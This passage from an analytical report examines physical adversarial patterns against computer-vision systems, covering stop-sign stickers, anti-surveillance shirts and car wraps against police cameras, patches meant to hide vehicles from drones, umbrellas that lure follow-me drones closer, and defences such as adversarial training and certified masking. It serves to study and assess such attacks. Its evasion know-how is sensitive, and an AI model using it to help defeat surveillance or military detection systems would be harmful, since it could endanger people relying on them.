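| Zhao and colleagues | 87.1% | 56.6% | 45.1% |
| Jia and colleagues | 47.5% | 3.1% | 5.2% |

(The last figure in a row can be higher than the one before it because a car at 35 mph crosses five metres in about a third of a second, which may be too short to store the sign.)

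RP2 hid the sign in every frame taken from 25 to 30 metres away, but in only a tenth of those taken from 5 to 10 metres. The calculation counts a detection at 5 metres as a failed attack, although a car travelling at 35 mph could not stop in that distance. The success rate for an attacker who wants the car to run the stop sign is therefore probably higher than 6.6%.

Zhao and colleagues designed both a hiding and an appearing attack, so the two can be compared directly. On the model used to compute them, the hiding attack was about three times as successful when averaged over all distances. Over the whole approach, however, the success rate was 87.6% for the appearing attack and 45.1% for the hiding attack. On six other models, the appearing attack reached 64.2% and the hiding attack 12.4%. All of these figures come from the formulas and from tests on research models.

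Spatial memorization explains only part of the rooftop result. None of the patterns deceived the one car without it, so those attacks must have failed for another reason, most likely that the patterns did not transfer. The only car the patterns did deceive has spatial memorization.

How far the asymmetry applies to a weapon depends on how its software responds to a detection. A drone that locked on to a vehicle after a single detection would be hard to hide from and easy to attract with a false target. Developers could make the software wait for several detections in a row, which would make appearing attacks harder and hiding attacks easier.

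### Shirts and car wraps against surveillance cameras

In 2026 two projects used patterns against the cameras that police use to watch streets. In *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, Koebler (2026) describes trying a green and pink shirt by the artist Simon Weckert. When Koebler held up the shirt, the box labelled "PERSON" disappeared from the screen, and it came back when Koebler took the shirt away.

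The camera was Weckert's own and ran an open-source version of YOLO, which he had also used to develop the pattern. The shirt is a response to police cameras at Kotbusser Tor, an underground station in Berlin, but the police have not disclosed which model those cameras use, and Weckert told Koebler he could not claim the shirt worked on them. The demonstration therefore tested the shirt only on a surrogate. It also doesn't show whether the pattern works when the cloth folds, because Koebler held the shirt up instead of wearing it.

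The other project, noRecognition, has run a test on a deployed product as well as tests on models. Its founder, the American cybersecurity specialist Bill Swearingen, designs patterns for clothing and cars. One target is Flock Safety's number-plate cameras. The company says more than 5,000 law enforcement agencies use them, according to OPB's *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (2026).

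Most of the project's figures come from simulation. Assodigitale's *A Def Con un pattern inganna le telecamere Flock* reports 31.7 million trials against 11 targets, with simulated printing and filming and full access to the models' weights. The patterns prevented detection in 90% of cases on YOLOv5, and in 148 of 240 cases (61.7%) on a detector extracted from a real camera. The second figure is more relevant because the software came from an installed camera, but that test also used image files and full access to the model's weights. The project has not shown one pattern that works against all 11 targets.

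The physical test took place in Las Vegas on 7 August 2026, during the Def Con security conference. Swearingen and the video channel Donut Media covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris with a pattern and drove it past a Flock camera. "We proved it was effective," Swearingen said afterwards, according to TechSpot. Centrum.cz's *Vzor vytištěný na fólii ošálí AI v dopravních kamerách* pointed out that this was one test on one camera, and that nobody had published the raw logs or an independent audit.

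The result looks weaker in Donut Media's video, which apparently shows the same test. According to Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026), the camera identified the unwrapped Yaris as a vehicle with more than 90% confidence. It still detected the car when the pattern covered only the body, and at times the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to respond only when the team had also covered the windows, so that the driver could not see out of them.

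Swearingen says that the camera saves a photograph only if its confidence is at least 75%. If so, the test was fairly easy, because the pattern only had to lower the confidence from just over 90% to below 75%, whereas the simulations counted an object as detected at anything above 25%. The wrap on the body still failed. Hiding a car is also difficult for the same reason as with road signs, because one confident detection is enough for the camera to save a photograph.

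The accounts don't mention a test with plain film over the body and windows. A car without visible windows is unusual, so the camera might have missed it whatever the pattern. Even if the pattern did work, it would make the car conspicuous to people. Carscoops remarks that a person could easily pick out the wrapped Yaris among a million cars.

Patterns of this kind also become outdated. Koebler notes that many earlier anti-surveillance designs no longer work, and Weckert plans a new pattern for each new version of YOLO. Centrum.cz reports that Swearingen keeps the strongest patterns secret so that camera operators cannot retrain their models on them. But the camera still records a car that the software fails to detect, so anyone who drives past with a secret pattern may be giving the operator training images.

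## Experiments with drones and overhead images

In the car-park tests, each car approached a sign head-on from about 50 metres away. A drone can film a truck from any side and from much farther away, so a pattern on the truck has to work under harder and less predictable conditions.

### What changes from the air

A pattern affects a model only through the pixels it covers, and from the air it may not cover many. For a camera pointing straight at an object,

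pixels across the object = f × L ÷ d

where L is the object's length, d its distance and f the focal length of the lens, measured in pixels. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, simulated a typical small drone's camera, for which f is about 711. From a height of 20 metres, a decal two metres wide is 71 pixels across. From 40 metres it is 36 pixels across, and from 60 metres only 24. A detail five centimetres wide covers almost two pixels at 20 metres but little more than half a pixel at 60, where it blends with the colours around it. A designer can use coarser shapes, but fewer of them fit on a roof.

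The attacker can't choose the viewing angle. A flat pattern on a roof appears half as long from 60 degrees off the vertical as it does from directly above, and about a third as long from 70 degrees. It may also appear at any rotation, because vehicles point in all directions, whereas a stop sign is nearly always upright. As a drone descends from 60 metres to 20, the vehicle becomes three times as wide in the picture, so the pattern has to work both as a small blur and as a large, sharp image.

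Haze, rain and poor light weaken a pattern's colours and edges, but they also hinder the detector. Woo and Lee added simulated weather to overhead photographs of cars without patches, and the detector's mean average precision fell from 56.2% to 34.2%. (This score runs from 0 to 100%. It rises when a detector finds the right objects with accurate boxes, and falls when it misses objects or raises false alarms.)

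On photographs without added weather, roof patches computed with simulated weather lowered the detector's confidence less than patches computed without it. But the patches computed with simulated weather lowered the detector's mean average precision slightly more, to 4.1%, compared with 6.0% for the others.

### Early patches on aircraft and cars

In *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (2020), Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues tried to hide aircraft, which are hard to cover with nets. Most worked at the Dutch research institute TNO, and two worked at the Dutch defence ministry. They expected software to screen drone footage and show an operator only what it had detected, so a person might never see an aircraft that the software missed.

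In one experiment, researchers pasted patches onto aircraft in satellite and aerial photographs. They designed the patches to deceive the YOLOv2 detector, using the method of Thys and colleagues. Since a parked aircraft can face any direction, they rotated the patches by random angles of up to 360 degrees, and the finished patterns were mostly circular. The table compares the detector's average precision with each patch to its precision with random noise of the same size. The large patch was a fifth as wide and high as the box around the aircraft, and the small one a tenth.

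| Patch | Random noise | Computed pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Large, on the aircraft | 52.3% | 5.6% |
| Small, on the aircraft | 94.0% | 37.8% |
| Large, beside the aircraft | 99.0% | 83.3% |

The large noise patch nearly halved the score, so much of the large patch's effect came from covering part of the aircraft. The small patch is better evidence that the pattern itself mattered, since a noise patch of that size lowered the score only a little. A less colourful version, designed to be harder to notice, was much less effective.

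The researchers did not print any of their patches. When they shrank the large patch to the size of the small one without recomputing it, its advantage over noise fell from 47 percentage points to 24, an early sign that a pattern made for one scale works less well at another.

A patch that hides an aircraft in this way may itself be detected. *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery* (2022) describes 24 patches computed to hide cars, vans, trucks and buses in drone photographs. Most made the vehicles much harder to detect, but most were themselves easier to detect than vehicles. The exceptions were two black-and-white patches, which differed from those used to train the patch detector. An army could therefore keep its patches from being detected for a while by changing their style.

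Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, printed patches and filmed them from above. They placed either a sheet of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on a car's roof or three strips on the ground around the car. A driver can park between the strips without altering the car. The researchers filmed a side street from the tenth floor of a building, 40 metres up, and a car park from a drone at 60 metres. The attack was white-box, and they computed each patch using footage of the place where they would use it.

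The researchers measured how much of the detector's original objectness score, its confidence that an object was present, remained with the patch in place. A lower figure means a stronger attack.

| Place and layout | Car | Score remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Side street, roof patch | Grey | 25–34% |
| Side street, roof patch | White | 20–29% |
| Side street, strips | Grey | 43% |
| Side street, strips | White | 75% |
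| Car park, roof patch | Blue | 21% |
| Car park, roof patch | Grey | 51% |
| Car park, roof patch | White | 75% |

A detector can still report a car after its score drops. Suppose it gives an uncovered car a score of 0.9 and reports anything above 0.5. If 75% of the score remains, the car scores 0.68 and the detector still reports it, but if 21% remains, the car scores 0.19 and the detector doesn't report it.

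Two of the cars allow a rough comparison of heights. When parked in the sun with a roof patch, the grey car kept 25% of its score at 40 metres and 51% at 60 metres, while the white car kept 29% at 40 metres and 75% at 60 metres. The cameras and patches also differed between the two places, so height may not be the only cause.

Du and colleagues did not print a random pattern for comparison. In image files of the car park, random patterns on the roof had lowered the scores by 51% on average. Outdoors, the computed patches lowered the grey car's score by 49% and the white car's by 25%, so covering the roof could by itself explain the result for these two cars. The blue car's larger drop is harder to explain this way, though the car stood in the shade and scored lower than the others even without a patch.

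In 2026 Woo and Lee repeated the digital part of this work. Strips around the car lowered objectness by 85.5% and a roof patch lowered it by 72.6%. The roof patch was slightly stronger when measured by mean average precision, which was 6.0% with the patch and 7.5% with the strips. They think the roof patch did better outdoors because it moves with the car, while the strips' effect depends on their exact position around it.

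But their outdoor figures are identical to those of Du and colleagues, whom they cite as the source. The 2026 paper therefore does not independently confirm that roof patches work better outdoors, and the finding rests on one set of films of three cars. Shrestha and colleagues cite the 2021 paper for the claim that patches still work outdoors, and the 2026 paper for a large gap between digital and physical results, although both claims rest on the same films.

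### What RAND's attacker needed to know

In 2022 Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, examined whether an enemy could use such methods against US forces. Their report, *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, describes a scenario in which one side searches for a valuable enemy asset with cameras, radar and intercepted signals. Software sifts the data and people check whatever it flags. The side hiding the asset can change only physical objects or its own transmissions, because anyone able to alter images inside the other side's computers could do far more damage. The study covered attempts to hide the asset and left decoys and other false targets for later work.

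A preliminary test measured how much an attacker gains from knowing the target model. The researchers trained a small classifier on CIFAR-10, the set of tiny photographs that Ilyas and colleagues also used. The classifier labelled 73% of unaltered images correctly. The researchers then attacked it with the fast gradient sign method under five assumptions about what the attacker knew.

| What the attacker had | Accuracy after the attack |
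|---|---|
| The model itself | 8% |
| Its training data and its design | 10% |
| Its design only | 15% |
| Its training data only | 16% |
| None of these | 18% |

Accuracy was thus only ten percentage points higher when everything was kept secret than when nothing was. It rose only to 20% when the attacker's training images were also blurred to imitate a different camera.

These figures probably exaggerate what an attacker could do without inside knowledge. The attack changed every pixel of an image file, which no sticker can do. Zhang and colleagues also suspected that the images in CIFAR-10 are so alike that an attacker can easily train a close copy of the target. The tests on production cars are a better guide to how well attacks transfer between independently built systems. In those tests, only 2 of 30 combinations of pattern, car and sign worked.

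The researchers tried two ways of limiting the damage. First, they split the training data among three models and kept two in reserve in case an enemy stole the first. But each model then had less data to learn from, and its accuracy under black-box attack was 10–12% instead of 18%. They also tried scrambling the pixels of every image in a way that an enemy would find hard to copy. This made the attacks much weaker but reduced the classifier's accuracy by 20% even without an attack.

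### A Jeep filmed from up to 400 feet

For the flight tests, the team drove a Jeep Wrangler around a remote property with buildings, dense foliage and open desert. A professional drone photographer filmed the Jeep from heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres), with and without printed patches. Some patches were on the Jeep and others lay on the ground along its route.

The researchers ran three Faster R-CNN detectors on the film, each trained on a different collection of overhead images so that together they covered a range of apparent vehicle sizes. The attacker had full knowledge of the detectors. In image files, the patches cut detection to nearly zero on all three.

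Outdoors, the patches had much less effect. At about 100 feet they disrupted two of the detectors, which drew separate boxes on parts of the Jeep instead of one box around the whole vehicle. Above that height, the camera could no longer resolve the patterns and the effect disappeared. Even at 100 feet the benefit was limited, because an operator who saw two boxes on one Jeep would still know where to look.

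The detectors were not well suited to the test. Two were trained mainly on satellite images of towns, none had a "Jeep" label, and one often labeled the Jeep a building. They still located it in most frames without patches, which provides a baseline for judging whether the patches hid it. But Zhang and colleagues did not publish success rates for each height, so the limit of 100 feet is only approximate and based on what they observed.

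They concluded that an enemy facing surveillance aircraft at long range would need patches at least the size of football fields, which would suit only targets that rarely move. This extrapolation is doubtful because surveillance aircraft carry longer lenses than small drones, and those lenses would magnify a patch on a truck's roof as much as the truck itself.

If the pattern needs more pixels to work than the detector needs to find the truck, it will fail at resolutions where the detector can still find the truck. This happened in the desert, where the detectors kept finding the Jeep from heights at which the patches had failed. An operator can exploit this gap at any distance by choosing a wider view or shrinking the image before the detector processes it, which is one of the precautions Zhang and colleagues recommend.

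### One detection every 3.3 seconds

Zhang and colleagues also argued that even a nearly perfect patch would not hide a moving vehicle from a video camera. They assumed a patch that works in 99% of frames and a camera that records 30 frames a second:

30 frames × 0.01 = 0.3 detections per second, or one every 3.3 seconds

A vehicle travelling at 36 km/h covers about 33 metres in 3.3 seconds. The researchers expected well-designed software to join scattered detections into an accurate track.

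The arithmetic is right if the failures fall on random frames, as an endnote to the study states. In that case, the 3.3 seconds is an average, and a vehicle has about a 5% chance of escaping detection for ten seconds. But successive frames are closely linked, as they are when a car approaches a sign. If the failures come in runs of 30 frames, the detector detects the vehicle only about once every 100 seconds, although the patch's success rate is still 99%. In the extreme case, the patch works throughout 99 flights out of 100 and fails throughout the other.

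The result also depends on whether the software acts on a single detection. If it requires two in a row to avoid false alarms, and the failures are random, the average wait grows from 3.3 seconds to more than five minutes.

The simulation by Shrestha and colleagues suggests that failures do cluster. They placed a two-metre decal on three vehicles in a computer-generated city and viewed them from many positions. The tables give the success rates against a model that labels every pixel of an image. It was one of the two models they had used to compute the decal. An attack succeeded when the model no longer located a vehicle it had located without the decal.

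| Height, looking almost straight down | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 19–30 m | 69.1% |
| 30–40 m | 18.2% |
| 40–50 m | 6.7% |
| 50–63 m | 3.6% |

| Angle from the vertical, all heights | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0–10° | 28.9% |
| 20–30° | 17.2% |
| 40–50° | 4.0% |
| 60–70° | 0.0% |

A drone hovering low and directly above a vehicle might therefore miss it for much longer than 3.3 seconds. A drone approaching from a distance would start in conditions where the decal hardly ever works. It would probably detect the vehicle early, and if its software then locks on, it may not matter that the decal works later. For an approaching drone, RAND's conclusion holds up better than the calculation behind it.

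### Radar, sound and simpler concealment

Synthetic aperture radar combines echoes collected by a moving aircraft or satellite into one detailed image, even at night. It doesn't register the colour of paint, so a printed patch has no effect on it. An attacker can instead use corner reflectors, pieces of metal that send radar signals straight back and appear as bright spots. A reflector one foot wide can appear as large on radar as an object of 500 square metres.

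Zhang and colleagues trained a detector to locate ten types of military vehicle in radar images and then added simulated reflectors. The detector's mean average precision fell from 57% to 32% when each vehicle had a reflector at its centre. Reflectors in random places had no effect. The score counts a detection as correct only if the vehicle type is also right, so the detector may have found some vehicles but misidentified them.

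When the researchers retrained the detector on images with reflectors, the score returned to 56%. The reflectors were again at the centres of the vehicles, so the test doesn't show whether an enemy could fool the retrained detector by moving them. Bright spots also draw attention, and an analyst might send an aircraft with a camera to check the place.

An enemy could also transmit false radar signals. These could fool people as well as software, so Zhang and colleagues saw no reason for anyone to use signals that fool only the software.

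One of their main findings is that simpler forms of concealment are often cheaper and more effective than adversarial patterns, though they measured this only for sound. A program identified Mandarin speakers correctly in 82% of recordings on average. Adversarial noise that listeners could not hear lowered this to 70%, ordinary static to 56% and a reduced sampling rate to 32%. Turning down the volume was less effective than the adversarial noise, lowering accuracy only to 75%.

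The comparison put the computed noise at a disadvantage, because the researchers had designed it to fool a different kind of program, one that turns speech into text. They did not test patches against nets, smoke or ordinary paint, so their finding for cameras is a judgement based on the size of the patches an army would need and the knowledge required to compute them.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies. They failed to reproduce some published attacks and suspected that other researchers had picked their best examples. They recommended combining several sensors, but warned that more than one can fail at once, as happened when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018.

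### Printable decals and a test on model cars

Shrestha and colleagues published their study in September 2026. Unlike most earlier researchers, they tested every computed decal against an ordinary one of the same size. They also restricted the decal to colours they had measured on their own printer and to a size that fits on a flat part of a vehicle.

Ordinary decals accounted for much of the effect on detectors. In the simulation, computed decals made four detectors miss 2.9% to 6.8% of the vehicles they had found before. Ordinary decals made them miss 1.1% to 4.9%, and the difference was never more than 2.6 percentage points. The researchers had used one of the four detectors to compute the decals, so a failure to transfer between models cannot fully explain the small difference. Some models that label every pixel were much more vulnerable, with a difference of up to 60 points between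 computed and ordinary decals.

A further test suggests that one pattern struggles to hide many vehicles because it isn't tailored to each image. The researchers chose 24 overhead images and computed a separate decal for each, still using only printable colours. All 24 decals succeeded, and on average they erased 26% of the vehicle's pixels outside the area they covered. The single decal computed to work on all vehicles succeeded in 42% of the same images and erased only 3% of the pixels outside the area it covered.

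An attacker who knew exactly which vehicle the drone would film, and from where, could therefore do much better, but soldiers painting a truck don't know this. The high success rates in papers that fit a pattern to one scene may come from the same advantage.

For the physical test, Shrestha and colleagues photographed two die-cast model vehicles with and without printed decals. A small model seen from nearby covers as many pixels as a full-size vehicle seen from farther away, as the formula at the start of this section implies. Of the 24 pairs of photographs, 21 corresponded to heights within the range of the simulation. In all 21 pairs, the detector found the vehicle both with and without the decals.

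Zero successes in 21 trials do not prove that the true rate is zero. The researchers calculated the highest rate that would still produce such a result at least 5% of the time:

1 − 0.05^(1/21) = 0.133

The test puts the success rate below 13.3% with 95% confidence, so it can't rule out the reported simulated rate of 12.1% for views from almost straight above.

Even this bound is probably too low. The formula treats the photographs as independent, but they came from only seven camera positions, and photographs from the same position are likely to succeed or fail together. Counting each position once gives a bound of about 35%. One of the photographs corresponding to a height below the simulated range was also a success, which fits the simulation's finding that decals work best from close up. Shrestha and colleagues warn against citing the bound for full-size vehicles outdoors, because it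 doesn't account for real paint, the air between camera and vehicle, or drone movement.

### Drones that follow a person at close range

*FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) studies drones that follow a person, as many consumer models can. The user selects the person on a screen. Like the trackers on some military drones, the software compares each frame with a stored image and draws a box around the person. In the common design that the study describes, the software doesn't measure the distance to the person. It treats a shrinking box as a sign that the person has moved away, and flies the drone closer until the box returns to its original size.

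Xie and colleagues printed computed patterns on umbrellas. When the person a drone is following opens the umbrella towards it, the tracking box shrinks onto part of the pattern. If the box shrinks to three quarters of its former width when the drone is 12 metres away, the drone flies forward until the box regains that width, at 9 metres. The researchers give 9 metres as the range of a net gun that could capture the drone.

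The researchers first tested the umbrellas on four trackers whose inner workings they knew. For safety, a person carried the drone towards the umbrella instead of flying it, and stopped when the tracker's box reached its original size. The runs started 6 to 12 metres away and all ended within 9 metres, though some had started within that distance.

Getting the drone to come within half a metre was harder, and ordinary patterns never did it. For two of the trackers, the researchers also computed patterns with extra detail that becomes visible as the drone approaches, so that the box keeps shrinking. These patterns brought the drone within half a metre every time.

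They then flew three commercial drones ten times each, without access to the software:

| Drone | Starting distance | Within 9 m | Within 6 m | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| DJI Neo | About 2 m | Already closer | Already closer | 60% |
| HoverAir X1 | About 2 m | Already closer | Already closer | 80% |

The controller's screen showed the DJI Mini 4 Pro's box shrinking onto the umbrella, which supports the researchers' explanation. They suspect the two smaller drones lack a check that the more advanced model performs on its tracker's output. Xie and colleagues informed both manufacturers before publication, and they mention no reply from either in their disclosure statement.

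Only one of the umbrellas deceived the commercial drones, so a patterned umbrella is not enough by itself. But the successful pattern contained a shape like a standing person, and may have worked partly as a picture of a smaller person. In tests on image files, this pattern succeeded 42.0% of the time against the tracker the researchers had computed it for. A photograph of the person being followed, pasted onto the umbrella, succeeded 46.3% of the time. Such a photograph might also have deceived the commercial drones, in which case the attack would be closer to a decoy. The photographs did worse when the person or the place changed.

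The patterns with extra detail, which had been the most effective on known trackers, transferred worst to other trackers. They succeeded there in 4.0% of cases on average, compared with 13.1% for the simpler patterns.

The experiment matters for weapons mainly because it shows that a pattern can disturb software that follows a target without labelling it, like the trackers on many drones in Ukraine. However, this attack draws the drone closer, so it doesn't help against a drone meant to hit the person or vehicle it follows. A defender would need a pattern that moves the tracker's box off the target altogether, and the umbrellas were designed to keep the box within their edges.

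### Close and distant views compared

The physical tests from above differ in almost everything besides distance, so they don't give a single range at which patterns stop working.

| Study | Distance | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | 2–12 m | Person with umbrella | Drones came closer in many flights |
| Shrestha and colleagues | Equivalent to 21–49 m | Model vehicles | 0 of 21 hidden |
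| Du and colleagues | 40 m | Parked and moving cars | 20–34% of score left with roof patch |
| Du and colleagues | 60 m | Parked cars | 21–75% of score left with roof patch |
| Zhang and colleagues | Up to about 120 m | Moving Jeep | No effect above about 30 m |

The results at 60 metres seem to contradict the Jeep test, in which the patches had already failed at half that height. One likely reason is that Du and colleagues computed their patches on footage of the car park where they ran the test, taken with the same camera and from the same height. They also counted a partial drop in confidence as an effect, whereas the RAND researchers looked for changes in the boxes. The cameras may also have differed in how many pixels covered each vehicle.

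In each study that varied the distance, the pattern usually weakened as the camera moved away. Xie and colleagues found that their umbrellas worked well in high-resolution video up to 20 metres, and might still work at 30 or 40. The decals in the simulation lost most of their effect between 20 and 40 metres. Both teams computed their patterns mainly for the conditions in which the patterns worked best, and neither tried to find the best pattern for long range. A coarser design might work better from high up but worse close to the ground.

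When a drone searches from a distance and then dives at its target, the pattern covers the fewest pixels during the search, when hiding from the detector would most help the people below. The pattern becomes sharp only in the final approach, when the software has usually switched from detecting vehicles to following one. None of the experiments described here tested a pattern through a complete drone attack, including both detection and tracking.

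## Tests of defences

Almost none of the models in the experiments described so far were protected against computed patterns. Developers can train a model on attacked images, erase patches from an image before the model processes it, or combine the model's answers so that no small patch can change the result. They can also leave the model unchanged and compare its output with other frames or sensors. Nearly all of these methods reduce accuracy on ordinary images somewhat or require more computing time. They also tend to work much better against an attacker who ignores them than against an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the pattern to get past it.

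### Training on attacked images

In adversarial training, the program attacks the model while training it, then adjusts the weights so that the model labels the attacked images correctly. It looks for the weights that minimise

average over training images of [ the largest J(f(x + δ), y) for any allowed change δ ]

As before, y is the correct label and J is the model's error. The attack searches for the change that makes J largest, and the training step then reduces the error from that change.

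In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network to read handwritten digits using images altered by their one-step attack, and the error rate on attacked images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Networks trained in this way often still failed against attacks that took many small steps, so Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained with a many-step attack. On CIFAR-10, their network labelled 45.8% of attacked photographs correctly, while an ordinary network got almost none right. But its accuracy on unaltered photographs was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training. Training also took several times as much computing, because every training step included an attack.

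That network had been trained to resist faint changes to every pixel rather than stickers. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) reported in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* that such training gave only limited protection against patterned spectacle frames and stop-sign stickers. Training worked much better when the images contained a rectangle with a computed pattern, placed where it did the most damage, even though the frames and stickers had other shapes.

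Defending against patches may also reduce accuracy less. Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020), in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, moved the patch during training and found no loss of ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 or German road signs, possibly because a patch leaves most of the picture intact, so the model can keep more of the faint features that help it with ordinary images.

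The main weakness of adversarial training is that the model may still fail against attacks that were not in its training set. RAND's retrained radar detector, for example, was tested only against reflectors in familiar positions. In a war, developers can retrain a model on footage of newly painted vehicles, but only after someone has filmed them. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of a US report on testing Air Force AI, concludes that defences prepared for known attacks are not effective against new ones. It also warns that too much adversarial training could let an enemy with limited access to the model work out which attacks the developers had prepared for.

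### Finding and erasing patches

A computed patch often has more fine, high-contrast detail than its surroundings. *Local Gradients Smoothing* (Naseer, Khan and Porikli, 2019) uses this difference to weaken patches. Its filter measures how sharply the brightness changes in each part of an image and dampens the areas with the sharpest changes before the classifier processes them. The classifier needs no retraining, but the filter can also blur gravel, leaves or lettering, which slightly reduces accuracy on ordinary images.

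A year later, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) attacked this defence in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*. They used patches covering about 2% of an ImageNet photograph. The classifier labelled 78% of the images correctly when the attacker ignored the filter, but 14% when the attacker accounted for it in computing the patch.

The attacker could use existing mathematics to account for the filter, because a program can simulate it just as it simulates a printer or camera. Attackers who want a pattern to survive printing already penalise fine detail, so some printed patches might get past such a filter even if nobody designed them to.

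*MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) cites this result among the failures that led researchers to develop defences with mathematical guarantees. Defences without such guarantees are called empirical because the evidence for them comes from tests against particular attacks.

Newer empirical defences use more than fine detail to find a patch. PAD looks for areas that have little to do with their surroundings. NutNet reconstructs each part of an image with a network trained on ordinary pictures, and treats the parts it reconstructs badly as patches. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) compared nine empirical and two certified defences on images with one, two or three patches. Average precision stayed above 80% throughout with PAD or NutNet, compared with about 70% with the certified defence ObjectSeeker. But those scores come from a single attack method, T-SEA,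 and could be much lower under another, whereas a certified score holds for every attack within the stated limits.

### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

The failure of the smoothing filter was typical. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at one leading conference, and found that seven depended on making the gradient useless. If a defence rounds the pixel values or adds random steps, the attacker's search has no reliable gradient to follow and stalls. The developers may then conclude that no misleading image exists when their attack has merely failed to find one.

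Athalye and colleagues replaced the obstructive steps with smooth approximations or averaged over the randomness. This defeated six of the seven defences completely and the seventh partly. One of the six resized each image at random before classifying it. They reduced its accuracy to zero with expectation over transformation, the averaging method that also helps printed patterns survive different views. Madry and colleagues' adversarial training did not depend on a useless gradient and was about as robust as published.

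Testing against adaptive attackers has become more common since then, but many of the tests are weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated 13 published defences, although the developers had generally tried to test against attackers who knew how the defences worked. No standard adaptive attack works on every defence, so somebody has to study each one to find its weak point. Developers have little reason to spend months on this once their own attacks have failed.

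In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues explain how to avoid such mistakes. Developers should state exactly what the attacker knows and may change, and should assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. They should also publish their code and report accuracy on unaltered images, because a model that gives every image the same label can't be fooled but is useless.

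Carlini and colleagues also recommend checking whether the attack itself is working. A many-step attack should do at least as well as a one-step attack, and a white-box attack at least as well as one transferred from a surrogate model. The success rate should rise as the attacker is allowed to change more, and reach 100% when there is no limit. If a patch covering the whole picture still fails to fool the classifier, the test is broken, because the attacker could have replaced the picture with a different one.

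### How masking can rule out a successful patch

A certified defence avoids this problem by proving that no patch within certain limits can change the answer, whatever its colours and position. The best-known example is *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021), which works with any classifier and covers parts of the picture with blank masks. The set of masks must include at least one that covers the whole patch, wherever it is.

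Imagine a picture of a truck, nine columns wide, with a patch two columns wide. Four masks, each three columns wide and starting two columns after the one before, cover every possible position. Suppose the patch is on columns 4 and 5 and makes the classifier answer "car". In the first round, the program applies each mask separately:

| Mask | Columns hidden | Classifier's answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1–3 | Car |
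| B | 3–5 | Truck |
| C | 5–7 | Car |
| D | 7–9 | Car |

Only mask B hides the whole patch, so a simple vote would give "car" by three to one. The program instead checks the minority answer by keeping mask B in place and adding each of the four masks in turn. The patch is already hidden, so the second mask only covers more of an ordinary truck, and all four answers are "truck". Because they agree, the program returns "truck".

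An attacker who knows this procedure might try to create a false minority answer. Suppose the patch makes the classifier answer "bird" when mask C is in place. The program keeps mask C and adds each mask in turn. Mask B covers the patch, and the answer changes to "truck". The second-round answers disagree, so the program rejects "bird".

The proof holds only if the classifier labels the picture without a patch "truck" under every single mask and every pair of masks. The developers check this, which takes ten checks in this example, for four single masks and six pairs. If the picture passes, the program can't return a wrong answer. The first-round answers can't all be "car", because the mask over the patch gives "truck". A wrong minority answer can't survive the second round, because one of the second masks removes the patch. A wrong majority answer can't be returned either, because the program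 returns the majority answer only if no minority answer survives, and "truck" always survives when it is in the minority.

Certified accuracy is the share of labelled test images that pass this check. It is a lower bound, since some images that fail the check may still be safe. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 labels, Xiang and colleagues certified 62.1% of images against any square patch covering 2% of the picture. On images without an attack, the classifier was 83.9% accurate with the defence and 84.8% accurate without it.

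The defence's main drawback is that it is slow. With 36 masks, classifying one image took about 0.67 seconds, during which a drone flying at 20 metres a second would travel more than 13 metres. Using fewer, larger masks cut the time to 0.08 seconds but lowered certified accuracy to 44.3%. Xiang and colleagues suggest checking only some of the frames in a video or running the masks on several processors at once.

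The guarantee also depends on the patch's size. If a seven-metre truck fills the width of a square picture, a patch covering 2% of the picture is about a metre across. For a patch covering a quarter of the picture, certified accuracy was 20.5%. In a smaller test of 500 images, dividing one patch's area between two patches reduced certified accuracy from 63.2% to 45.8%. The proof doesn't apply if the patch is larger than the defender assumed, so it offers little assurance for a truck painted from end to end.

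### Newer certified results

Certified accuracy can be much lower on images more relevant to cars or weapons. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) applied PatchCleanser to the German road-sign collection, assuming a patch covering 2.4% of the image. The original method certified only 1.7% of images with one network and 4.8% with another, because the networks misread signs when masks covered part of them. One mask can presumably hide a digit that distinguishes two speed limits.

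Training the networks on masked signs raised the certified figures to 53.5% and 60.0%, but lowered ordinary accuracy with the defence by 0.6 and 2.4 percentage points. The researchers also tested an actual attack, using digital patches computed against the undefended networks. Under this attack, accuracy was slightly lower with the original PatchCleanser than with no defence (72.8% instead of 76.1% on one network), while the version with extra training reached 80.9%. The researchers trained each network only once, so another run might give somewhat different results.

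*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports 75.5% certified accuracy on ImageNet for a 2% patch, using just one round of masks. This would be a large improvement, but the figure is not an established guarantee until somebody proves that the voting rule is sound. The paper's theorems concern how many masks are needed to cover every patch position. The voting rule favours a label that appears exactly as often as there are masks covering each position, which is once in the truck example. If an attacker produced the answers "car", "truck", "bird" and "bird", then "car" and "truck" would each have one vote, and the rule would favour both.

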